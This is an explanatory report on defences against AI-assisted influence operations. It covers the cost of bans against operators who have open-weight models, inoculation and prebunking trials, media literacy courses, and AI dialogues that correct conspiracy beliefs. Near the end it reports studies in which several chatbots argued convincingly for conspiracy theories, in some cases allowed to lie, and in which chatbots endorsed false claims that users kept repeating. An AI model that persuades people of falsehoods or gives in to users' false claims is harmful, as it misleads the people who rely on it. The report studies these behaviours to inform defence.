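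None of these figures measures performance on propaganda, where the gap between open and closed models probably matters less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that either kind is adequate for tasks that take under eight hours, and that closed models do better on longer ones. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has a stake in the comparison. But translating a post or rewriting a news story takes a person an hour or two at most, and DC Weekly's operators were already using GPT-3 for such work in 2023.

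A few months' lead could matter more for an operation that a model plans and runs by itself. In Anthropic's tests in the spring of 2026, only its two newest models could do most of this work. The best open models have probably reached a similar level of general ability since then, though general scores only roughly predict performance on such a specific task. Restriction seems to have given defenders some months they could have used, but it will not provide lasting protection unless the lead grows.

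Hardware is another obstacle, since the best open models are far too large for an ordinary computer. An operator can pay a hosting company to run one, but that company could then see the prompts. CopyCop avoided this by choosing a model small enough to run cheaply, but it was well behind the best open models of 2025.

### What a ban costs the operator

Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, worked out when an operator saves money by using AI and how much a company can add to the bill by catching misuse. The model covers only the cost of writing short posts. It compares a worker who writes every post with a worker who reviews drafts from an AI model and throws out the bad ones. There are five quantities:

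- w is the worker's hourly wage.
- L is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour.
- α is how many times faster the worker can review a draft than write a post.
- IC is the cost of running the AI model to produce one draft.
- p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit.

A post written by hand costs w/L. Each AI draft costs w/(αL) + IC, and the operator needs 1/p drafts on average to get one usable post. AI is therefore cheaper when

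(w/(αL) + IC) × 1/p < w/L

Running the model costs very little compared with labour, so AI saves money roughly when p > 1/α, where p is the share of AI drafts that are usable and α is how many times faster a worker reviews a draft than writes one. If she reviews five times as fast as she writes, AI saves money once slightly more than one draft in five is usable.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and speeds of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reports about Russian propaganda outfits. For α he used 2 to 10, based on studies of programmers. He then drew 10,000 random combinations of these values. On average, AI became worthwhile when 25% of its drafts were usable. With 75% usable, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, or more than two-thirds of the writing costs. The 95% interval for that saving is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

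Musser models monitoring by assuming that the company catches the operator with probability λ on each draft, and that each detection costs the operator P, which he sets at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, enough to open a new account. If the operator's only alternative is writing by hand, a fairly reliable model is not worth using when the company catches 4% of drafts. When the company catches fewer than 0.1%, monitoring makes almost no difference.

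The result changes once an open model is available. Let p₁ be the usable share from the restricted model and p₂ the share from the open one. The operator stays with the restricted model only while

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The left side is the expected cost of detection per draft, and the right side is the value of the restricted model's better drafts. When the cost of detection exceeds that value, the operator switches to the open model, and stricter monitoring doesn't raise the operator's costs any further. If the open model is 90% as reliable as the restricted one, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, monitoring can add at most $250,000 over 10 million posts, or 2.5 cents per post. Elsewhere Musser gives a maximum of $740,000 for models that produce usable drafts 75% and 70% of the time. This appears to be a mistake, because these models are closer in reliability,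 so the maximum should be lower. His formula and average inputs give about $100,000 for 10 million posts.

To illustrate the limit with invented figures, suppose a worker earns $12 an hour and can either write 5 posts or review 25 drafts in that time. Suppose also that running costs are small enough to ignore.

| Method | Cost per draft | Usable drafts | Cost per usable post | Cost of 10,000 posts |
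|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker writes every post | None | None | $2.40 | $24,000 |
| Restricted model | $0.48 | 80% | $0.60 | $6,000 |
| Open-weight model | $0.48 | 60% | $0.80 | $8,000 |

A ban adds at most $0.20 a post, which is the extra cost of switching to the open model. The operator may find it cheaper to open another account. If that takes an hour, it costs $12, which is less than the cost of switching if the new account lasts for more than 60 posts. Without the open model, the operator would have to go back to writing by hand, and a ban could add as much as $1.80 a post. The open model therefore reduces the maximum cost of a ban by almost 90%, even though a quarter fewer of its drafts are usable.

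Setting up an open model also has a fixed cost, so small operations have less reason to switch. Musser supposes that an operator could adapt an open model to match a restricted one for $600. If the company behind the restricted model caught one draft in a thousand, the switch would pay off after about 130,000 posts. The Bangladeshi operator is known to have produced only about 3,300 items, so rotating accounts was probably the sensible choice. CopyCop's network was publishing over 19,000 articles a month at an earlier stage, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, and at that rate would have passed the threshold in seven months. The comparison is rough because articles are longer than posts and $600 is a 2023 estimate, but both operators' choices fit the calculation.

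Musser's penalty for getting caught does not include exposure. An operator caught by OpenAI or Anthropic may also lose its fake accounts and websites, and a public report may name its employer. That could be a far greater loss than two hours' work. In Musser's framework, a higher penalty gives the operator a stronger reason to switch to an open-weight model, while the cost of switching stays the same. Sharing indicators therefore does the most damage to operators who have not yet switched, and deters the others from coming back.

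### Operators who do not switch

Some operators keep using supervised models even when they have alternatives. The two Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 got around its regional block to write about American data centres and tariffs, though capable Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI called this ironic and said it could not determine the reason. ChatGPT may have written more natural English than the Chinese models, or the staff may have been used to it. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement took a stranger risk by giving ChatGPT internal reports that described the unit's own local models.

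Musser anticipated some of this. He doubted that propagandists always look for the cheapest method and thought many would settle for whatever was easy to use. Russian operations, for instance, were slow to adopt deepfakes, although many people had predicted a flood of them. Officials who are paid to produce posts and have no budget of their own to protect may have little interest in saving labour. Some managers might lose staff and status if a machine did the work.

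These cases show that a good open model doesn't make bans pointless. But OpenAI can't see the operators who left or never came, so the cases don't show how many stay. Musser suggests that a quick ban might lead some operators to give up on AI altogether, but the repeat offenders whom OpenAI reported to Anthropic evidently had not.

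## Prebunking and inoculation

Prebunking prepares the audience, so it can help even against operators who run their own models. Google has shown prebunking videos to hundreds of millions of people. In experiments, the videos usually help people recognise a manipulation technique when a researcher asks about it. There is much less evidence that they change what people believe or share when nobody is asking.

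### A warning and a weakened example

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s. He thought a weakened argument could prepare the mind for a stronger one, as a weakened virus in a vaccine prepares the body for the real one. An inoculation message first warns people that someone may try to mislead them, which gives them a reason to be on guard. It then presents a mild version of the misleading argument and refutes it, so that they have an answer ready when they meet the full version. Some people use "prebunking" more loosely, and *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that the word also covers simple warnings and labels, which may not meet the definition of inoculation.

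*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) distinguishes inoculation against a particular piece of misinformation from inoculation against a technique. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the first kind, using a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. People who read only the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%, while people who read an inoculation message before the petition raised theirs from 85% to 92%. The message therefore seems to have informed people as well as protected them.

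Prebunking a particular claim requires knowing roughly what the claim will be. An election office can do this for predictable lies, for example by publishing the real polling hours with a warning that false ones may circulate. It would have had more trouble predicting that Russian operators would get a school in Peru to hold an event about Stepan Bandera. Training people to recognize manipulation techniques covers claims that nobody predicted, but people then have to notice the technique for themselves.

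Researchers have made games and short videos that teach people to recognize manipulation techniques. In the 15-minute game *Bad News*, the player creates fake news and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation, has the support of the British Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization. Players work out the tricks themselves, whereas McGuire's original method gave people ready-made rebuttals. Advertisers can show a video to almost anyone, including people who would not choose to play a game.

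### Recognising a technique

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran the best-known video experiments, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). With Jigsaw, a unit of Google, they made five videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. They used humorous, non-political examples to avoid putting viewers on the defensive.

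In six experiments, 6,464 American adults watched either one of these videos or one about freezer burn, then rated ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The researchers measured the gap between ratings of the two types. In the first five experiments, the videos widened this gap by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations when people rated whether a post used the technique, but by only 0.10 to 0.32 when they rated how trustworthy it was and 0.10 to 0.22 when they rated whether they would share it. Two of the five videos had no statistically significant effect on willingness to share.

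The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements for Americans who had recently watched political or news videos. About 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a single headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. One headline read, "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from similar users who had not seen a video.

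The videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques by about 5%, or at most about five extra correct answers per hundred viewers. The effect size was 0.09, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. All the test headlines contained one of these techniques, so viewers who had only become more inclined to see manipulation everywhere would also have scored better.

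A later field study on Instagram, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy et al., 2026), reports a much larger gain but has a weaker design. In February 2025, 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 saw a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. One to ten days later, 59.6% of the viewers who answered a quiz correctly identified fearmongering in an invented headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group.

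Instagram's advertising tools don't allow true random assignment, so the researchers used birth months to form the control group, a reasonable substitute. However, they quizzed only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached, and these viewers were probably more interested in the subject than the average user. Fewer than 1% of the people who saw the quiz answered it.

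The quiz had one question with two possible answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma", so guessing would have scored about 50%. The control group scored 38%, which suggests that many people did not understand the terms. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning a technique's name rather than from noticing the technique. Google, which promotes these videos, funded the study.

Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested videos from the largest prebunking campaign so far, which reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. The videos covered scapegoating, discrediting opponents and taking material out of context. In surveys of 19,735 people, the videos made viewers better at recognizing manipulation. The results extend earlier findings to more countries and to election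 material, but the surveys did not measure the campaign's effect on the YouTube users it reached.

### Sharing without a prompt

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people scrolling through a feed look for manipulation when no researcher reminds them to. In four experiments with 3,832 participants, the team showed the emotional-language video partway through a simulated feed and recorded participants' likes, shares and time spent on each post.

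The video had almost no effect when the feed contained real tweets. It also failed to reduce sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used a mixture of techniques. Sharing of manipulative posts fell only when every post in the feed came from the researchers' set on emotional manipulation, and then by just 0.16 standard deviations. The results with real tweets are weaker evidence against the video than they seem, because those tweets were emotional but not necessarily manipulative, and sharing an honest post doesn't show that a viewer failed to learn from the video. The failure with the mixed feed is stronger evidence because that feed was a fairer test.

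McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, had a more encouraging result with another simulated feed, which showed real misinformation posts to 2,430 people in Britain. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts, and it worked better than tags marking them as false.

The most direct attempt to measure sharing in real life was inconclusive. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, spent about $15,600 on two Twitter campaigns in 2021 and 2022. They listed almost 970,000 people who followed accounts that had posted misinformation, and assigned them to either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in what people posted or retweeted. In the first campaign, about 0.47% of each group's tweets with links linked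 to unreliable sites.

However, Twitter's privacy rules meant that only about 7.5% of the people on the list could have seen a video, and the researchers could not tell which ones. This would have diluted any effect to less than a tenth of its size. The researchers also got significant results in opposite directions depending on how many hours before and after the campaign they compared, so a team that chose its time window after looking at the results could have reported either a success or a backfire.

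None of the YouTube, Instagram and Twitter trials measured whether seeing a video reduced people's belief in a false story. *Prebunking for Democracy* (Foos, 2026) registers a trial that will compare several training formats on cost and on their effects on discernment and resistance to sharing misinformation.

AI could speed up the prebunking of particular claims, because a model can draft a rebuttal in seconds. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a system by Malek and colleagues that uses language models to identify COVID-19 misinformation, sort it by topic and write counter-messages. They tested it on existing data sets and did not measure how its messages affected real users. Faster writing would help most when defenders learn of a story before it spreads. It would save little time in teaching people to recognize manipulation techniques, since one training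 video can be used for years.

AI can also manipulate people in conversation, which is a newer problem. *AI Watchdog* (2026) notes that the evidence on prebunking comes mainly from static material such as posts and headlines. In a chat, a manipulative reply may come between several helpful ones, and nobody knows whether prebunking would help people notice it.

### Decay and boosters

Most experiments test people immediately after the training, including 35 of the 42 studies in the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. To protect people throughout an election campaign, the effect has to last for weeks.

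Maertens and colleagues tracked the effects of text, a game and videos over about a month, in five experiments with 11,759 participants. The climate message's effect fell from 0.74 standard deviations immediately after reading to 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29. The game, *Bad News*, began with a similar effect of 0.78, but this fell to 0.24 after nine days and was no longer statistically significant. The comparison slightly favours the text, because readers only had to remember a rebuttal to one claim, while players had to apply six techniques to new material.

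The emotional-language video had a smaller effect at first, about 0.30, but the effect was still 0.23 after 29 days. But Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same video's effect decayed within 48 hours. Maertens and colleagues are also inconsistent, since they write in their abstract that video effects can last a month and in their discussion that the effects lose significance within two weeks. One possible explanation is that a quiz straight after the video helps people remember it. Maertens and colleagues found that testing can work as a booster, and ordinary YouTube users don't get a test.

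The gain from the Instagram video was still about 22 percentage points after five months. The video taught only one technique, which may have made it easier to remember. But fewer people responded to the follow-up, and they were probably not the people who had answered the first quiz, so the researchers could not track how much any individual remembered.

Maertens and colleagues also tested three boosters, given about nine days after the emotional-language video. One repeated the video, another only warned viewers again about the threat of misinformation, and the third only explained the technique. The explanation worked best. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 among people who had seen it, compared with about 0.25 for the other two boosters and 0.23 with no booster.

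The researchers conclude that people lose protection mainly because they forget the training. This fits with the failure of the extra warning and with *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, which suggests that people need to feel enough threat to start resisting but that more threat does not necessarily help. However, memory can't be the whole explanation, because people who watched the original video twice remembered its content at least as well as those who saw the explanation, but were worse at distinguishing manipulative posts from neutral ones.

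### Better judgement or more suspicion

After training, people may catch more false stories because they have become better at telling them from true ones, which is called discernment, or because they have become more suspicious of all stories. Someone who calls every story false will catch all the false ones without any discernment. Signal detection theory separates the two effects.

Suppose that before training people flag 60% of false items and 30% of true items as false. Afterwards they flag 70% of the false items and 40% of the true ones. The usual measure of discernment is sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

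d′ = z(share of false items flagged) − z(share of true items flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve. It is zero for 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. Before training, d′ is 0.253 − (−0.524), or about 0.78. Afterwards it is 0.524 − (−0.253), also about 0.78. People have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

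| | False items flagged | True items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| After training that improves discernment | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

A study that tested only false items would find the same 10-point improvement in both cases. The difference matters because most of what people read is not fake. If 5 of every 100 items in a feed are false, the suspicious readers in this example wrongly flag 19 more true items for each extra false one they catch. This would help an operator who wants people to doubt genuine news.

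Subtracting the percentage of true items flagged from the percentage of false items flagged does not always distinguish better discernment from greater suspicion. Suppose the true items are so obvious that people flag only 5% of them before training and 10% afterwards, while the share of false items flagged rises from 50% to 64%. The gap grows from 45 points to 54, but d′, the signal-detection measure of discernment, stays at about 1.64. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues compared average ratings in their laboratory studies, so a rise in suspicion could have contributed to some of their gains.

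Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection to five earlier papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Participants had rated news items on a seven-point scale. The researchers treated each point as a possible cut-off between "true" and "false", and calculated how well the ratings separated true items from false ones across all the cut-offs. The resulting score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

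Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled eight sets of results from people who played inoculation games and five from control groups, who played Tetris or nothing. Discernment, the ability to tell true news from false, improved by 0.17 standard deviations among the players and 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Suspicion rose by 0.57 among the players and 0.16 in the control groups, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that the games mainly make people more inclined to call any news false.

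The evidence that the games increase suspicion is stronger than the evidence that they leave discernment unchanged. Because there were so few control groups, the effect on discernment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, a range that includes worthwhile improvements. In the largest data set, discernment among 13,564 *Bad News* players improved slightly, from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to differences in how ambiguous the true and false items were, but there was no control group to test that explanation.

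Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis that also used signal detection theory. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general.

This is a substantial answer to the critique, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own extended group. If their invented misinformation was unrealistically easy to recognise, for example, that flaw would affect the whole analysis, however many people took part. Stafford still thinks the new analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works.

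Stafford also cites a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence that inoculation makes people more sceptical without improving discernment. But *From emergence to amplification* describes the study as covering fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The study therefore shows that warnings about misinformation can make people more suspicious, but not that inoculation does.

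Some of the disagreement may be about what people are supposed to discern. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments by Pennycook and colleagues with 7,286 participants. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify the technique, but they got better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense because a true report of a massacre may be full of emotional language, while a false report about interest rates may have none.

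Better training may reduce the risk that inoculation makes people suspicious of real news. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises to inoculation games that told players whether their judgements were right, as described in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. Discernment improved, mainly because players became better at recognising real news. A video advertisement could include an example of honest emotional writing for the same reason, though it would have very little time for one.

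On this evidence, training people to recognize a manipulation technique probably helps them spot posts that use it in an obvious way. The evidence that it makes them better judges of news in general is much weaker.

### Cost and false names

The YouTube campaign reached people cheaply, at about $0.05 for each view of at least 30 seconds. The videos produced at most about five extra correct answers per hundred viewers, so each extra correct answer cost a dollar or more. The researchers tested people only within a day of viewing.

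The Instagram campaign cost $8.25 per thousand impressions, and the average user saw the video more than twice. This comes to about 2 cents for each person reached, or 16 cents for each person who watched at least half. At the same rate, a government could reach ten million people for about $200,000, though only about 1.2 million of them would watch at least half the video. The government would have to pay again for each booster.

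A campaign that trains readers to notice scapegoating or emotional language would do little against an accurate-looking article published under a false name. Iranian operators placed articles by invented journalists in real outlets, and such articles can be calm, well argued and mostly true. Operators probably lose little by avoiding crude manipulation, since the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were most persuasive when they used facts and evidence.

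The laboratory studies of the five videos could not have shown whether viewers got better at judging sources, because the researchers blacked out the name and picture on every post. *Bad News* teaches players about impersonation, but a player who remembers the lesson still can't tell from an article alone that its author doesn't exist.

Once someone has uncovered the deception, a warning that names the fake institute or journalist would work better. Editors are the best people to warn, because there are far fewer of them than readers and they can ask a contributor for proof of identity. Readers could also learn to look up unfamiliar authors, which is closer to what classroom courses and tip sheets teach. If they learn only to distrust unfamiliar names, they will reject real journalists who are just starting out along with the invented ones.

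## Media literacy teaching and AI-assisted correction

Media literacy programmes range from a one-page list of tips to a course lasting several months. Most teach some version of three skills:

- Checking the source. The reader asks who published a claim, whether the author exists, and whether that person is in a position to know.
- Reading what others say about the source. Instead of studying the page itself, the reader searches for independent accounts of the outlet or the claim. Researchers call this lateral reading.
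- Recognising emotional pressure. If a message makes people angry or afraid and urges them to share it at once, they should stop and check it first.

Many people also learned to spot fakes by looking for errors, such as bad grammar or, in AI images, hands with too many fingers. These cues no longer help much, because current models write fluently and usually draw hands correctly. A reader who expects fakes to look sloppy may even trust a polished article by an invented journalist and doubt an honest one by someone writing in a second language. A leftover chatbot reply, like those on CopyCop's sites, still shows that a page is fake, but a page without such errors may be fake too.

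AI has also weakened two technical checks. A reverse image search can expose an old photograph with a new caption, but a newly generated image has no earlier copy to find. Searching for sentences from DC Weekly's copied articles exposed the copying until the site's operators began rewriting the articles with GPT-3.

Checking the source works better against AI-written text because it doesn't depend on how the text reads. A model that writes well still can't give an invented journalist a real career. But checking takes effort. Fortune exposed the deception at the International Burke Institute by contacting one of its supposed experts, which few readers would do. Lateral reading also requires someone independent to have written about the source, and an operator can set up several sites that cite one another as credible. Watching for emotional pressure still helps against crude propaganda, but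 not against a calm, factual article.

### Tip sheets and short lessons

Guess and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested tips that took a few minutes to read and were modelled on a Facebook campaign that had reached people in 14 countries. The tips widened the gap between accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5% in a nationally representative American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India. Belief in mainstream headlines also fell, though less than belief in false ones.

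These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was, since the gain in India was only 0.11 standard deviations. The improvement also weakened over time, and the University of Exeter's account of the research concludes that people need regular teaching. The tips had no effect on a population in India with less internet access who received them face to face. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested an hour of in-person training in India during the 2019 elections, which also did not work.

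Schools teach for much longer than an hour, but researchers had little evidence on whether longer courses work. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, cites a review of community health literacy programmes that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 articles.

### The Bihar experiment

In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested a longer course with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. They randomly assigned about half the villages to media literacy lessons and the rest to lessons in conversational English. Each course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The media literacy students learned about biases and how to judge sources and check claims. They also practised correcting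 a relative, with one student playing a parent who shares misinformation at dinner.

All the lessons used health examples. False health beliefs were common, and 55% of the control group thought that exorcism could cure snake bites. In the weeks after the course, the researchers asked students to rate eight health stories, six of which had not come up in class. Students in the media literacy villages scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on discernment and 0.21 higher on judging sources, even though only about half of all students had attended every session of their course.

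Four months later, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students. The gain in discernment was still 0.26, and it was 0.31 for political news, which the course had not covered. The students' parents had also become better at telling true from false.

| Programme | Length | Gain in discernment (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Tips online, India | A few minutes | 0.11 |
| Video, Côte d'Ivoire | Four minutes | 0.12 to 0.15 |
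| Training in person, India | One hour | No effect found |
| School course, Bihar | Six hours over 14 weeks | 0.32, and 0.26 after four months |

Longer courses did better in this comparison, but the programmes also differed in their audiences and test questions. An ordinary school might get weaker results than the Bihar course. The Bihar students had volunteered, and the organisers chose 50 teachers from 400 applicants, including journalists and fact-checkers, because the state's regular teachers were overburdened and often absent.

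Some of the measured gain may also come from suspicion, which can look like discernment when the true stories are obvious. Nearly all the students already believed the true stories in this test, such as the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Belief in the true stories fell slightly at first. Four months later, that drop was no longer detectable, but the students still believed fewer false stories, which suggests they had learned more than distrust.

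The course changed students' beliefs more than their behavior. It had no overall effect on whether they volunteered to counter misinformation in their community, though boys became more willing.

### Finland

Finland has taught media literacy in its schools for many years, spreading it across ordinary subjects. Admirers often credit this teaching for Finns' resistance to propaganda. They may be right, but Finland also has a free press, good schools, high trust in institutions and long experience of Russian pressure, any of which could produce the same resistance. International rankings of media literacy don't show which explanation is correct, because their scores can include press freedom, school results and social trust.

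Finland's language may also have protected it. Only about five million people speak Finnish, so foreign operators once had to find one of the few people who could write it well, just to reach a small audience. AI translation has removed much of that obstacle, so Finland's past record may overstate how well its people would cope now.

A comparison within Finland is difficult because the whole country teaches media literacy. Researchers could learn more if a government introduced a new course in randomly chosen schools a year before the others, much as the Bihar team did with villages. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the next study will compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools.

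### Distrust of reliable news

Whether extra suspicion does harm depends on how trusting people already were. Pfänder and Altay's 2025 meta-analysis, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news. They were also slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, so on average they already leaned towards doubt.

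For such people, a course that mainly adds suspicion could do more harm than good. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that American adults came to doubt both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. A patient who dismisses a real warning about a tumour may be worse off than one who believes a harmless myth.

Students in Bihar, by contrast, tended to trust almost everything they were told. Amar and colleagues argue that a little extra doubt is justified there because respected Indian outlets also spread false stories. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, some of these outlets broadcast video game clips as combat footage.

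Teaching can also reduce belief in false news without this side effect. In *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, participants were less likely to believe false political news four weeks after an intervention and no more doubtful about real news. But the evidence that they had become better at telling the two apart was mixed, because the conventional test was statistically significant while a Bayesian test leaned towards no effect. Lateral reading should be less likely than a general warning to make readers doubt real news, because a reader who looks up an unfamiliar outlet may find good reasons to trust it.

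### Conversations that correct false beliefs

A language model can correct false beliefs by answering each person's own reasons for holding them. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, in about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something else.

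On a 100-point scale, the conversations reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another, a fall of about 20% from the starting level. In the first experiment, the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant return to the old belief.

These figures come from the original publication, which contained errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems while it investigates. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data. Their main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original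 abstract, and they still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time to find out why the conversations work.

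| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | A single tailored message | 11.8 |
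| 2 | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment would probably have missed differences of less than about six points, so features such as openness about the AI's purpose may still matter somewhat. Participants' belief that they were talking to an AI does not seem to explain the result. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

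Researchers have also tried the method on political beliefs that an influence operation might exploit. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. Conversations with an AI model reduced their confidence in those claims, most among the firmest believers. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Quick correction matters when a conspiracy theory is new, but the model has fewer established facts to work with.

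The participants were paid volunteers, and in *Just the Facts* they were better educated and less religious than Americans in general. Members of one research group worked on most of these studies, which makes Nyhan's results especially useful.

People who consult a chatbot on their own may get less help. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had Americans use ChatGPT to check climate claims. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, so the people most in need of correction may be the least inclined to trust it. Chatbots can also endorse false claims. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a test of seven models in which users repeated the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies endorsed it.

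A friendly manner can make such errors more harmful. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if it was badly wrong. Tools for verifying its answers made them more sceptical.

Correction also does little against true statements from an invented speaker, such as the Chinese operators' complaints about data centres.

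### Restricting persuasion without losing correction

The abilities that make a model good at correcting false beliefs also help it spread them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it.

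If a developer trained its model never to challenge a user's beliefs, the model would be less useful for both propaganda and correction. This would mainly hurt defenders, because a propagandist could switch to an open-weight model, while an election office or a charity would be more likely to stay with one that its developer supervises. Rules on use can also hurt defenders. For example, OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages could stop a party from sending thousands of voters a tailored answer to a fabricated story about its candidate.

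Restrictions on falsehood do less damage to correction. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them stayed about the same, at 11.0. In some conversations, the model started gathering accurate facts to support the theory and ended up arguing against it. In *Just the Facts*, a model told only to inform people corrected their beliefs as well as one told to persuade them. A developer could therefore limit deliberate persuasion and keep most of the benefit, as long as the model is still allowed to contradict users and give its reasons.

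GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without any instruction to be truthful. When asked to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

An accuracy rule still allows true but misleading arguments. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, models arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

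In the same experiments, the deception was easy to undo immediately afterwards. After a model without safeguards had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, and belief fell to about six points below where it had started. But the researchers knew exactly whom the model had misled and what it had told them, and defenders rarely know either when they face an influence operation.

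### Who can be reached, and how soon

School courses reach young people first, but most voters left school long ago. If a country started teaching every 14-year-old this year, the oldest students would be 24 after ten years, and about one in nine adults aged 18 to 79 would have taken the course, assuming year groups of equal size. Covering half of those adults would take roughly 34 years, and the early students would have to remember what they learned. Teaching several year groups at once would shorten the wait, as would the benefit to parents that the Bihar team found.

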